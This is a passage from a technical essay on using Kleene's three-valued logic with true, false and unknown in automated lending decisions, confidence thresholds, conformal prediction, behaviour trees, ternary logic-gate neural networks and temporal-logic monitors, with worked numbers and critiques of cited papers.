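List and Pettit prove that other voting rules can't escape the problem either, as long as they share certain features of majority voting. Suppose the propositions include A, B, "A AND B" and its negation, and each judge holds complete and consistent views on them and accepts whatever follows from those views. No rule for merging the views can meet all of these conditions:

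- It works for every combination of views that such judges might hold.
- It ignores who holds which view.
- It decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, by the same test for all of them.
- The merged views are complete (they include each proposition or its negation), are consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

A group has to give up one of these conditions. A company can let its directors overrule the vote, which drops the second. A court can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which drops the third. List and Pettit also consider it workable to give up completeness, which a third truth value makes possible.

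The lender has to change the operator that merges the votes, not just adopt K3 as the logic. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites a result by Porello that majority voting is consistent under some non-classical logics, but K3 doesn't help here because the employees' votes contain no U, and on known inputs K3 agrees with two-valued logic.

Raising the threshold can prevent contradictions. Suppose more than two thirds of the judges accept each of A, B and NOT (A AND B). Fewer than a third then reject each one, so at least one judge accepts all three, which no consistent judge does. A threshold above two thirds therefore rules out this contradiction. A rule with three premises, like the employees', needs more than three quarters, and each extra premise raises the threshold further. Even then, the merged views can have gaps. If three of four judges must agree,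 and one judge rejects only A while another rejects only B, then A and B are both T, but "A AND B" has only two votes and is U.

### Why consensus cannot contradict itself

Consensus avoids both the contradictions and the gaps. K3 formulas are information-monotone, so evaluating a formula on the consensus values of its inputs gives either the consensus of the judges' own conclusions or U. Majority voting does not guarantee this, because the majority of T, T and F is T, which contradicts the judge who gave F.

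The lender can also take the consensus on every proposition separately, including conclusions. If the consensus is T for both A and B, every judge accepts both and so accepts "A AND B", which makes the consensus on that T as well. The same argument works for any inference valid in K3. It assumes that each judge's conclusions follow from that judge's own inputs, which isn't guaranteed with language models. Some models in Gorbett's tests accepted both a claim and its opposite. It is safer to ask a model only about the inputs and let a program apply the rule.

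Merging the inputs can still give U when the judges all conclude F, as it did with Ben and Chloe. Merging the conclusions would give F, but whether that is better depends on the applicant. Suppose again that there are three independent examiners, each right 80 per cent of the time on each of two inputs, and that their mistakes on one input are independent of their mistakes on the other.

| Inputs that are really true | Inputs merged: T | Inputs merged: F | Conclusions merged: T | Conclusions merged: F |
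|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 26.2% | 1.6% | 26.2% | 4.7% |
| One | 0.4% | 51.6% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| Neither | under 0.1% | 76.2% | under 0.1% | 88.5% |

The two methods approve the same applications, because each requires every examiner to accept both inputs. The extra verdicts from merging conclusions are all refusals. They are correct for applicants who fail a requirement, but they nearly triple the rate of wrongful refusals for applicants who meet both. If the rule were an OR, the extra verdicts would all be approvals.

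## Turning confidence scores into true, false and unknown

Most AI systems return a number, such as a probability of 0.93 that a payslip is genuine, and a program has to turn that number into T, F or U before K3 can use it. The usual method is to set two cut-offs, with T above the higher one, F below the lower one and U in between. The right cut-offs depend on how serious the mistakes would be.

### Chow's rule

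Suppose a wrong verdict costs L, an abstention costs c and a right verdict costs nothing. If a verdict has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)L on average, so it is no dearer than abstaining when

(1 − p)L ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c/L

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. If an error costs the lender 10 and a phone call to the employer costs 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. "The payslip is genuine" is then T at a probability of 0.9 or more, F at 0.1 or less, and U in between. If a call costs at least half as much as an error, the lender has no reason to abstain, because the more likely of the two answers is right at least half the time.

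The two kinds of error can have different costs. If approving a forged payslip costs 20 and rejecting a genuine one costs 5, the same reasoning gives T for scores of 0.95 or higher and F for scores of 0.2 or lower.

Suppose we apply a threshold to a batch of 100 payslips on which the model's probabilities are accurate. The model gives its answer a probability of 99 per cent on 40 payslips, 95 per cent on 20, 85 per cent on 20 and 60 per cent on the other 20.

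| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate of verdicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.4 | 1.0% | 64 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1.4 | 2.3% | 54 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 4.4 | 5.5% | 64 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 12.4 | 12.4% | 124 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate of the verdicts against coverage. The row with the lowest penalty is the one for accepting the 95 per cent group and rejecting the 85 per cent group, as a threshold of 0.9 requires.

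A lender that can't put a price on abstaining can fix a maximum error rate and seek the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as minimising expected cost: accept verdicts below some level of risk, abstain above it, and if necessary choose at random among cases exactly at that level. With a maximum error rate of 5 per cent, for example, the lender can accept the verdicts on the first 60 payslips and on a random 16 of the 20 in the 85 per cent group, with 3.8 expected errors in 76 verdicts. But each of those 16 verdicts has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so at the earlier prices the lender would do better to phone, even though the overall error rate is within the limit.

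All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. If the model reports 0.95 on payslips but is right about only 85 per cent of them, each verdict costs 1.5 on average, whereas abstaining costs 1. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the exact knowledge that Chow's rule needs is impossible to have in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A lender whose model is overconfident only about genuine payslips could then raise only the threshold for T.

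### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) work out what this guarantee means for yes-or-no questions when the system may abstain.

The lender needs past payslips that it knows are genuine or forged, and a score for how unusual a payslip looks among others of the same kind. The program first treats a new payslip as genuine and calculates the share of genuine payslips, including the new one, that look at least as unusual. It then treats the new payslip as forged and does the same calculation with the forged payslips. A label stays in the prediction set if its share is above ε, the error rate the lender has chosen.

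Suppose the lender has 99 payslips of each kind. Seven of the genuine ones look at least as unusual as the new payslip, so the share for "genuine" is 8/100 = 0.08. Only one of the forged ones does, so the share for "forged" is 2/100 = 0.02.

| ε | Labels in the set | Truth value of "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | genuine, forged | U |
| 0.05 | genuine | T |
| 0.10 | none | U |

The set is guaranteed to contain the right label in at least 1 − ε of cases. This holds for any model, provided that old and new payslips are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. If forgers switch to better software, the payslips are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee may not hold.

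The guarantee also covers the cases in which the lender gets no verdict. A set with both labels always contains the right one, and an empty set never does. When the overall error rate is exactly ε, which takes random tie-breaking between equally unusual payslips, it splits into two parts:

ε = P(empty set) + P(one label) × (error rate of the verdicts)

With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 payslips, the lender should expect 50 errors. If 600 sets contain both labels and 400 contain one, all 50 expected errors are among the 400 verdicts, an error rate of 12.5 per cent. If 20 sets are empty and 600 contain one label, the empty sets account for 20 errors and the other 30 are among the 600 verdicts, a rate of 5 per cent. The lender can estimate these rates from the counts without knowing any right answers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy when there are few verdicts, and that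 it needs a correction when the lender keeps reusing the same set of past examples.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to each verdict. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payslips are forged. With ε = 0.05, about 495 of the 9,900 genuine payslips get a set that omits "genuine". If none of those sets is empty, all 495 payslips get the verdict F. At most 100 F verdicts can be correct, since only 100 payslips are forged, so more than four in five F verdicts are wrong.

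An empty set means that the payslip looks odd both as a genuine one and as a forgery. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues read this as a sign of an unfamiliar case, and a set with both labels as a sign of an ambiguous one. That reading is reasonable for a small ε, but empty sets also appear when a model can separate the two classes perfectly. None of its one-label sets is then wrong, so by the formula, a share ε of the sets must be empty. The payslip in the table lost its last label only because the lender raised ε to 0.10. Whatever the cause, U is the right value to give K3, since the payslip is still either genuine or forged.

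The lender can't always get the coverage it wants by adjusting ε. In one of the paper's tests, on chemical data, a simple nearest-neighbour method never produced one-label sets for more than about 40 per cent of cases.

### What rounding loses

A threshold that suits one proposition can be wrong for a rule that combines several. Suppose a loan rule has ten conditions, and an accurate model gives each a probability of 0.95. All ten pass the 0.9 threshold and are marked T, so their conjunction in K3 is also T. But if the conditions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

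Rounding can also discard a conclusion that the probabilities justify. Suppose the lender refuses an application if the payslip is forged or the identity is stolen, and the two events are independent, each with probability 0.8. Both round to U, and U OR U is U, but the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

| Rule | Probability of each input | K3 on rounded inputs | Probability of the result | Result rounded at the end |
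|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of ten | 0.95 | T | 0.60 | U |
| OR of ten | 0.05 | F | 0.40 | U |
| OR of two | 0.80 | U | 0.96 | T |
| AND of two | 0.20 | U | 0.04 | F |

Unjustified verdicts do more harm than unjustified abstentions. With the costs given earlier, approving a loan at a confidence of 0.60 costs 4 on average, while abstaining and making a phone call costs 1. Abstaining at 0.96 also costs 1, but a verdict would have cost only 0.4 on average.

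The probabilities in the table assume that the inputs are independent. If the lender doesn't know how the inputs are related, the AND of the ten conditions could have any probability from 0.5 to 0.95. It is 0.5 if no two conditions ever fail together, because their ten 5 per cent chances of failure then add up to 50 per cent. The OR of the two grounds for refusal could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so U is a fair answer. K3 returns U here for the same reason that it returns U for "p OR NOT p".

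Adding up the chances of error also gives a safe way to set thresholds. To be 90 per cent sure that ten conditions all hold, however they are related, the lender can require 99 per cent confidence in each. If the conditions were independent, the threshold would fall only to 98.95 per cent.

### Kyburg's lottery

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published an extreme version of the ten-condition problem in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* presents it with a lottery of 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and a rule that accepts any statement with a probability of at least 0.99. The rule accepts "ticket 1 loses" and the same statement about every other ticket. Together, these imply "every ticket loses", but the rule also accepts "one ticket wins", which is certain.

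The ten loan conditions still had a 60 per cent chance of all being true, but "every ticket loses" has no chance, because the tickets' 1 per cent chances of winning add up to 100 per cent. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because in a large enough lottery each ticket's chance of losing exceeds any threshold below 100 per cent.

We can't both accept propositions that are merely probable and hold that the conjunction of any two acceptable propositions is acceptable. Kyburg rejected the conjunction principle and called insisting on it "conjunctivitis". He thought people who accepted only certainties would have almost no beliefs about the world. In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven describes the same conflict for the "Lockean thesis", the seemingly innocuous view that it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough.

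In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) adds a case without numbers, which he first published in 1965. A careful writer believes every statement in their book, yet says in the preface that some errors must remain. These beliefs can't all be true, but the writer seems perfectly rational.

A program that uses K3 can't follow Kyburg, because T AND T is T by definition, but it can be stricter about which inputs count as T. Much AI work did the opposite, treating any conclusion that passed the threshold as certain and joining it freely to others. Makinson calls this practice "quick and dirty" and admits to having followed it himself. He finds it too coarse where better information is available, and proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule with a calculable limit on the error. He also discusses a weaker, lossless rule, due to Hawthorne, that allows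 two propositions to be joined when one of them is certain. Under this rule, a lender can safely combine one model score of 0.95 with any number of facts it has on record, but not with a second uncertain score.

### Whether to keep the probabilities

If the probabilities are trustworthy, the lender should keep them until the end and apply Chow's rule once, to the conclusion. The costs L and c belong to the loan decision, and there is no reason why the same threshold should suit each of its premises. (Rounding late also matters in training: Damera and colleagues train their ternary circuits on continuous values and round them to three only afterwards.)

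Reliable probabilities are hard to obtain, however. A rule with ten true-or-false conditions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so a full description takes 1,023 probabilities. Assuming that the conditions are independent reduces that to ten, but the assumption can be badly wrong. If the scores for "forged payslip" and "stolen identity" both come from one blurred scan, they may be wrong together, and the true probability may be close to 0.8 rather than the calculated 0.96. The lender would then refuse an application that it should have checked. Three values are easier for a model to produce than accurate probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule for two classes requires only knowing which side of the threshold the probability is on. A model trained only for that task does not have to distinguish 0.92 from 0.98.

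Three values also make a rule easier to audit. When K3 returns U, the log shows which inputs were unknown and which of them could still change the result, and an employee can check the result by hand. If multiplying ten scores of 0.95 gives a final score of 0.60, an auditor can't trace the low score to any single input. But rounding also hides information from the auditor, because a T that began as 0.91 looks the same as a T from a signed document.

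Probabilities also lack K3's guarantee that filling in missing inputs can't overturn a true or false result, since new evidence can lower a probability from 0.96 to 0.3. But that guarantee depends on the known inputs being correct. If ten independent inputs each have a 0.95 probability of being correct, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is wrong.

So the guarantee is most useful for recorded facts and least useful for rounded scores. A program can therefore run the rule in K3 first with the recorded facts marked T or F and every model score marked U. A fraud flag on file then settles the application, whatever scores the models give the payslip. If the result is U, the program can turn to the scores that can still change it. It can use them as probabilities if the lender trusts both the scores and their independence. Otherwise, it can use them in K3 with a threshold strict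 enough for the number of premises.

### Why a machine returns U

So far, U has mostly meant that a score was too close to the middle. Automated systems also return U for other reasons, and the lender's next step should depend on the reason.

| Reason for U | Example | Would more training data help? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The employer hasn't replied | No | The reply |
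| Unfinished process | A robot is still driving to its goal | No | Time |
| Noisy case | A blurred scan fits a genuine or a forged payslip | No | A better scan or another kind of evidence |
| Unfamiliar case | The payslip comes from a country the model has never seen | Yes | Examples from that country |
| Conflicting sources | Two examiners disagree | Only if one is a model that lacked it | A check that shows who is wrong |
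| Badly posed question | "Does the spouse earn enough?" for a single applicant | No | A different question |

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain why more examples don't remove noise. If genuine and forged payslips overlap in every feature the model is given, a million more payslips will overlap in the same way, though another feature might separate them. More data also won't fix a model that is too simple for the task, such as one that draws a straight line between classes whose real boundary is curved. The task then needs a more flexible model, which may itself need more training data.

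More data helps most with unfamiliar cases, although new examples won't repair a broken sensor, and forgers can keep designing payslips to mislead the model. Unfamiliar cases are also easy to miss, because a model can be inaccurate far from its training data and still give a confidence of 0.98, and Chow's rule will then accept the verdict. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before it reaches the model. Such a filter can catch unfamiliar inputs but usually not ambiguous ones, so a careful system also needs to check the model's own confidence.

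Many robots and video game characters run on behaviour trees, which build a plan out of smaller tasks. Each task reports success, failure or, while it is unfinished, "running". A sequence carries out its tasks in order and needs all of them to succeed, while a selector tries them in order until one succeeds. Matheu, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis*, treat success as T, failure as F and running as U. In their example, a robot drives to A and then to B, but visits a charger on the way if its battery is below 80 per cent. Until it arrives, "the robot has reached B" is U. They also use U for borderline measurements, so a condition is T if the measured quantity clears its limit by a margin δ, F if it falls short by δ, and U in between.

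The order of tasks matters in a behavior tree's sequence, unlike in Kleene's tables. In *Implementing Behavior Trees using Three-Valued Logic*, de Souza (2020) gives a sequence the value U whenever its first task is running, even if the second is bound to fail, because the second hasn't started. This is McCarthy's left-to-right AND. Tasks that run side by side follow Kleene's AND if both must succeed and Kleene's OR if one is enough. Because the world can change while a robot works, de Souza prefers trees that check every task again at each step, so that a robot making coffee notices if somebody has emptied the kettle. "The kettle is full" then changes from T to F, which K3's guarantee doesn't cover.

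Some unknowns may be resolved when a running task finishes, but others never will be. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, gives "not known yet" and "unknowable" separate truth values. Suppose a loan requires an employer's letter that hasn't arrived and a tax record that no longer exists. Basu's AND of the two is "not known yet", because a bad letter would make it false. If the letter is good, the value becomes "unknowable". Waiting can therefore lead to a refusal but never to an approval, and the lender couldn't tell this from a single U.

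Most of these reasons fit K3, because the proposition is in fact true or false. A badly posed question is the exception. It can't be completed as either true or false, so Bochvar's "meaningless" suits it better. Aldini and colleagues use separate truth values for the different readings in part of their system. A lender can more simply ask whether the applicant is married before asking what the spouse earns.

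## Neural circuits and monitors that compute with unknown

The systems described so far apply K3's tables to values that come from elsewhere, such as a blank field or a rounded score. Researchers have also built neural networks whose parts pass U to one another. They hope such a network will abstain when it lacks enough evidence, without a separate program to decide when it should.

### Training a circuit of three-valued gates

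A logic gate network is a neural network made of gates such as AND and OR instead of the usual weighted sums. Each neuron has two inputs, and training decides which gate it becomes. But gradient descent, the standard training method, works through many small adjustments, and no small adjustment turns AND into OR. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the usual solution for two-valued gates in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*. During training, each neuron computes a weighted blend of all 16 possible gates, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Afterwards, the neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which leaves a plain circuit that runs fast and needs little computation.

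With three values, each neuron would need 19,683 weights. In February 2026, Damera and colleagues published a method that needs nine, which they call polynomial surrogate training. F, U and T become −1, 0 and +1. A gate's table has nine entries, and a polynomial with nine coefficients can match any nine entries exactly:

p(a, b) = w₁ + w₂a + w₃b + w₄ab + w₅a² + w₆b² + w₇a²b + w₈ab² + w₉a²b²

Higher powers would add nothing, because a³ = a when a is −1, 0 or +1. In this form, Kleene's AND is

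½(a + b + ab − a² − b² + a²b²)

and the consensus operator is ½ab(a + b). For a = +1 and b = 0, the AND polynomial gives ½(1 − 1) = 0, so T AND U is U. For a = −1 and b = 0, it gives ½(−1 − 1) = −1, so F AND U is F.

The polynomial also accepts values between −1 and +1, so gradient descent can adjust the coefficients gradually. Suppose a neuron finishes training as

0.4a + 0.4b + 0.6ab − 0.5a² − 0.4b² + 0.5a²b²

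To turn it into a gate, the program evaluates it at the nine input pairs and rounds each result to −1, 0 or +1:

| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −1 | −0.6 → −1 | −0.9 → −1 | −1.0 → −1 |
| a = 0 | −0.8 → −1 | 0.0 → 0 | 0.0 → 0 |
| a = +1 | −1.0 → −1 | −0.1 → 0 | 1.0 → +1 |

The rounded table is Kleene's AND. To keep rounding errors small, training adds a penalty called the commitment loss, which is the average squared distance between the entries and their rounded values. This loss is about 0.024 for this neuron. The penalty starts near zero, so that the entries can change freely at first, and grows during training.

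Damera and colleagues describe the commitment loss as a bound on what rounding costs. It does measure the rounding error of each gate, almost by definition, but it doesn't limit the loss of accuracy. In the unrounded network, gates pass one another values such as 0.3, which the nine entries don't cover, and errors in one layer feed into the next. The effect is clear on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

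| Neurons | Binary circuit | Ternary before rounding | Ternary circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 48.9% | 45.4% | 42.6% |
| 96,000 | 51.4% | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| 144,000 | 51.7% | 51.5% | 38.5% |
| 192,000 | 52.0% | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| 512,000 | 53.0% | 52.1% | 48.4% |

When network size increased from 96,000 to 144,000 neurons, the paper's measure of rounding error fell from 0.253 to 0.074, but the accuracy lost to rounding fell only from 14.1 to 13.0 points. Only the largest network reduced that loss to 3.7 points. The ternary networks trained 1.5 to 3.1 times faster than the binary ones because a polynomial takes less computation to evaluate than a blend of 16 gates.

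The ternary circuits also use a far wider range of gates. The one with 144,000 neurons contains 14,375 different gates, while a binary circuit has only 16 to choose from. This variety didn't make the ternary circuits more accurate. There was some reason to expect it to help, because Park and colleagues found that widening a binary network on CIFAR-10 mostly added near-duplicates and accuracy levelled off. Only 197 ternary gates are information-monotone, so at least 98 per cent of the different gates in the 144,000-neuron circuit are not. The circuit therefore uses K3's three values without K3's guarantee that a settled answer stays the same when a missing input arrives.

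### Can only a ternary circuit abstain?

Damera and colleagues argue that the main advantage of ternary circuits is abstention, for which binary circuits have "no analogous mechanism". They tested this on five two-class sets of points in the plane. In one set, Moons, the classes are two interlocking crescents. Each circuit has 200 output neurons, 100 for each class, and picks the class whose outputs have the higher total. The difference between the totals, called the margin, serves as a measure of confidence.

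| Data set | Binary, all points | Ternary, all points | Ternary, most confident 90% | Ternary, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 91.8% | 85.8% | 90.2% | 98.1% |
| Circles | 97.0% | 78.2% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| Spirals | 63.2% | 64.2% | 65.4% | 78.2% |
| Gaussians | 90.5% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 99.5% |
| Ring Sector | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.9% | 100.0% |

The binary circuit is more accurate on four of the five sets. The paper calls this comparison misleading because the ternary circuit scores 98.1 per cent on the half of Moons it is confident about, while the binary circuit scores 91.8 per cent on all of Moons. But the binary circuit could also skip its least confident half, since it too has two totals and a margin between them. It made about 41 errors on the 500 Moons test points, and it would match the ternary circuit's 98 per cent if at most five of those errors were in its more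 confident half. The paper doesn't report how many were.

The paper's appendix makes the fair comparison on CIFAR-10, and the binary circuits do better. When each circuit answers only the half of the images it is most confident about, the largest binary circuit is right on 70.3 per cent of them and the largest ternary circuit on 61.5 per cent. The binary circuit is also ahead at the three smaller sizes compared, and when each circuit skips only the tenth it is least confident about. At the largest size, the binary circuit is already more accurate on all images (53.0 per cent against 48.4), but it also gains more from skipping half of them (17 points against 13), so its margin is the better guide to which answers to trust.

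The figures for "unknown" are also easy to misread. The paper's 52.9 per cent for Moons is the share of output neurons that returned 0, and the circuit still chose a class for every point. On CIFAR-10, the same figure rose from 9.3 to 24.6 per cent in the largest network. Damera and colleagues explain the rise as a kind of pruning, in which rounding turned poorly trained neurons into gates that add nothing to the totals, so those zeros have little to do with doubt about a particular photograph.

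The Gaussians provide better evidence. They are two overlapping clouds of points for which the researchers could calculate the best accuracy any classifier can reach. As they moved the clouds apart, the share of neurons returning 0 fell along with the unavoidable error, and the zeros were concentrated where the clouds overlapped, so the zeros carry some information about uncertainty. But when the clouds were so far apart that the best classifier would be wrong on only 0.2 per cent of points, 37.5 per cent of the output neurons still returned 0, and the ternary circuit was wrong on 6.5 per cent of points. The paper says that the ternary circuit "chooses to abstain", although almost no points were ambiguous at that distance. The binary circuit matched the best possible accuracy at every distance.

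The third value may help more at the input. Both kinds of circuit receive each coordinate as a comparison with three thresholds, but the ternary circuit receives U when the coordinate falls within a band around a threshold. Halving the band's width raised the ternary circuit's accuracy on Moons from 85.8 to 95.0 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent with no band and 91.8 per cent for the binary circuit. U locates a coordinate more exactly than "above" or "below" does, so this gain comes from finer measurement. The researchers compared the widths on the test points themselves, which slightly favours the best one.

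### Rules about time

K3 has a more natural use in monitoring, where a program checks a running system against a rule. Many such rules are about time, so part of the evidence is always still to come.

Engineers often write these rules in signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on measurements, such as "the robot is at least a metre from the wall", with the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. "Always" is an AND over the steps in its window, and "eventually" is an OR. If steps that haven't happened yet count as U, Kleene's tables determine the rule's truth value. If the robot must keep its distance for six steps and has done so for three, the rule is T AND T AND T AND U AND U AND U, which is U. The rule becomes F as soon as the robot gets too close, and T only when it has kept its distance for all six steps.

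The logic can also measure how well a rule is met, called its robustness, by replacing AND and OR with the minimum and maximum of the measured distances from each limit. For an unfinished window, *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) computes the range of robustness values that are still possible. The verdict is T if the whole range is above zero, F if it is all below zero, and U if it includes both positive and negative values. *mstlo* (2026), a monitoring tool, lets users choose among this range, a verdict as soon as the rule is settled, and a verdict only after the window closes.

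The choice between K3 and supervaluation also arises in monitoring. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses a related logic whose rules don't need deadlines. The logic's standard three-valued verdict is T if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, F if every continuation violates it, and U otherwise. Computing that verdict is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than the coNP-complete problem of checking every completion of a formula. Applying Kleene's tables step by step takes polynomial time and never gives a wrong T or F, but it returns U for "p OR NOT p" about a step that hasn't happened.

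Some rules never get a verdict under either method. "Every request is eventually granted" has no deadline, so any recording could continue in a way that satisfies or violates it. Bartocci and colleagues compare two recordings of seven steps. In one, every grant came two steps after its request, and the last request has just been made. In the other, the last request has already waited longer than the earlier one did. Both get U, although an engineer would worry only about the second. Their method uses the longest wait so far to call the rule "presumably" satisfied in the first recording and "presumably" violated in the second. This forecast is more useful than U, but a late grant could prove it wrong.

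### A monitor that can lose its inputs

In May 2026, Damera and colleagues published a monitor that learns to make such forecasts. At each step, a circuit of ternary gates takes in the current conditions, such as "the robot is heading towards the goal", and a memory of three-valued digits from the previous step. It returns a verdict and an updated memory. The memory starts as all U. The verdict covers steps that haven't happened yet, so the circuit has to rely on patterns learned from past trajectories.

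Its advantage is supposed to appear when a sensor fails. An ordinary recurrent network also carries a memory from step to step, but it stores that memory as continuous numbers, none of which is reserved for "unknown". Losing a reading can therefore flip the network's verdict between "safe" and "unsafe". Damera and colleagues prove two guarantees for a circuit made only of information-monotone gates.

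First, a circuit with no constant gates gives no verdict when it has no evidence. An information-monotone gate that returns +1 or −1 for two zeros returns the same value for every pair of inputs, so it is a constant gate. Every gate in this circuit must therefore return 0 for two zeros. When all the conditions and the whole memory are U, the first layer of gates returns only zeros, and so does every later layer, including the one that gives the verdict.

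The second guarantee is that losing an input never flips a verdict. The proof follows the one for K3 formulas, with layers of gates in place of connectives. If the circuit runs twice from the same memory, once with every reading and once with one reading replaced by 0, each gate outputs either the same value in both runs or 0 in the second. A verdict of +1 can therefore become 0 but not −1.

The paper states this for a single step, but the argument extends to later steps. After the first step, every digit of memory is also either the same in both runs or 0 in the second, so the same argument applies to the next step. A sensor could therefore be dead for the whole journey without ever flipping a verdict. But as in K3, the guarantee covers only missing readings. A faulty sensor that reports "clear" in front of a wall can still flip a verdict, and a forecast that was wrong with every sensor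 working can stay wrong when one fails.

### Why most gates qualified and some didn't

The guarantees hold only if every gate is information-monotone, and training doesn't ensure that. Rounding each neuron separately, as in the February method, works badly here because errors feed back into the circuit through its memory. Damera and colleagues instead record the unrounded network's verdicts on the training trajectories. Then, working from output to input, they try replacements for each gate and keep whichever gate brings the circuit's verdicts closest to the recorded ones. They repeat this until the match stops improving, which takes three to seven rounds.

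The first phase chooses from the 172 non-constant gates that are monotone in the truth order, which keep the memory stable. A second phase replaces these with gates that are also information-monotone wherever doing so lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Only 17 gates have both properties, and restricting the choice to them from the start made the monitor much less accurate. In the finished circuits, 76 to 86 per cent of the gates were of these 17 types.

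According to the paper, its guarantee still applies to the qualifying part of the circuit. That is true if none of that part's inputs come from gates that fail the condition, but an engineer needs a guarantee about the verdict. If a verdict depends on 20 gates, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of qualifying, the chance that all 20 qualify is about 1 per cent. A gate that doesn't qualify won't necessarily cause a flip, so engineers have to test the monitor to find out how it behaves.

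The rules don't require any of the offending gates. Damera and colleagues show that AND and OR, which are both information-monotone, are enough for the memory of an exact monitor. They also use the rule to set the size of the memory. "Always" and "eventually" get one digit for each step in their window, and "until" gets two. The paper presents this as a minimum, but a smaller memory can be enough. For example, to tell whether a condition with no missing readings held for all of the last six steps, a monitor only needs to remember how long ago the condition last failed. There are seven possibilities (one to six steps ago, or longer), and two three-valued digits can store nine.

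### What happened when inputs went missing

The researchers tested the monitor on six rules and 816 simulated journeys through a maze, each 20 steps long. One rule requires the robot to keep heading towards the goal until it gets there.

Training needs a correct verdict for every step, and these verdicts were computed from the complete journey in two ways. "Compute-then-quantize" calculates the robustness from the exact measurements and rounds the result to T, F or U. "Quantize-then-compute" rounds each measurement first and then applies the rule. Rounding keeps values in order, and the rules use only minimum, maximum and change of sign, so both methods would produce the same labels if they used the same cut-offs everywhere. In practice, quantize-then-compute gives U more often.

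The table shows averages over the six rules. Accuracy is how often the monitor's verdict matched the one computed from the complete journey. For preserved verdicts, the researchers hid one condition at a time and counted how often the verdict didn't flip between T and F. Lattice compliance, a stricter measure, compares every set of visible conditions with every larger set that contains it, and requires the smaller set's verdict to be U or match the larger set's verdict.

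| Monitor | Accuracy | Verdicts preserved | Lattice compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluation of the steps seen so far | 38.2% | – | – |
| Ternary circuit, compute-then-quantize | 69.8% | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| Ternary circuit, quantize-then-compute | 64.0% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 71.4% | 91.3% | – |

Both ternary circuits would have scored 100 per cent in the last two columns if every gate had qualified. The ternary circuit with compute-then-quantize labels flipped 8.3 per cent of its verdicts, only slightly fewer than the ordinary network's 8.7 per cent. With quantize-then-compute labels, the ternary circuit flipped 3.3 per cent but was 7.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

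Those figures suggest that the labels mattered more than the gates. The researchers trained the ordinary network only on compute-then-quantize labels, and the two designs were about equally steady when trained on those. The paper lacks a comparison with an ordinary network trained on the labels with more U's and with some of its inputs hidden during training. Such a network might also flip less often, although its design would not guarantee it.

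Preserved verdicts should also be read alongside abstentions, because a monitor that always returned U would score 100 per cent. The researchers tested one rule with five conditions, hiding more and more of the inputs. The quantize-then-compute circuit never flipped a verdict, abstained more as inputs disappeared, and abstained completely when none were left. The compute-then-quantize circuit preserved 96.8 per cent of its verdicts but never abstained. It kept returning T or F as inputs disappeared, which the first guarantee was meant to rule out. The ordinary network also never abstained, and it preserved 94.2 per cent of its verdicts.

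The third value let one circuit fail safely, but only after training on labels that often used that value. The guarantee remains untested because none of the learned circuits met its condition.

### Building the circuit from the rule

An engineer who already has a written rule can avoid the problem by building the circuit directly. In October 2026, *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) showed how to convert any rule in its version of temporal logic into a circuit using only AND, OR, NOT and the constant U. All of these are information-monotone, so losing an input can't flip the verdict. But instead of forecasting, the circuit returns U until the evidence settles whether the rule holds, like the exact evaluation that matched only 38.2 per cent of verdicts in the maze. The paper doesn't repeat the maze test.

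The circuit is meant for planning a robot's movements. If it provides a smooth score, a planning program can try small changes to a movement and keep those that bring the rule closer to T. The AND polynomial is a poor score for this. When one input is U, it reduces to ½(x − x²), which is 0 at x = 0, rises to 0.125 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The values at both ends are correct, since U AND U (x = 0) and T AND U (x = 1) are both U, but a program trying to raise the score would stop at x = ½ and leave the condition unmet. This would happen often, because steps beyond the end of a plan are always U.

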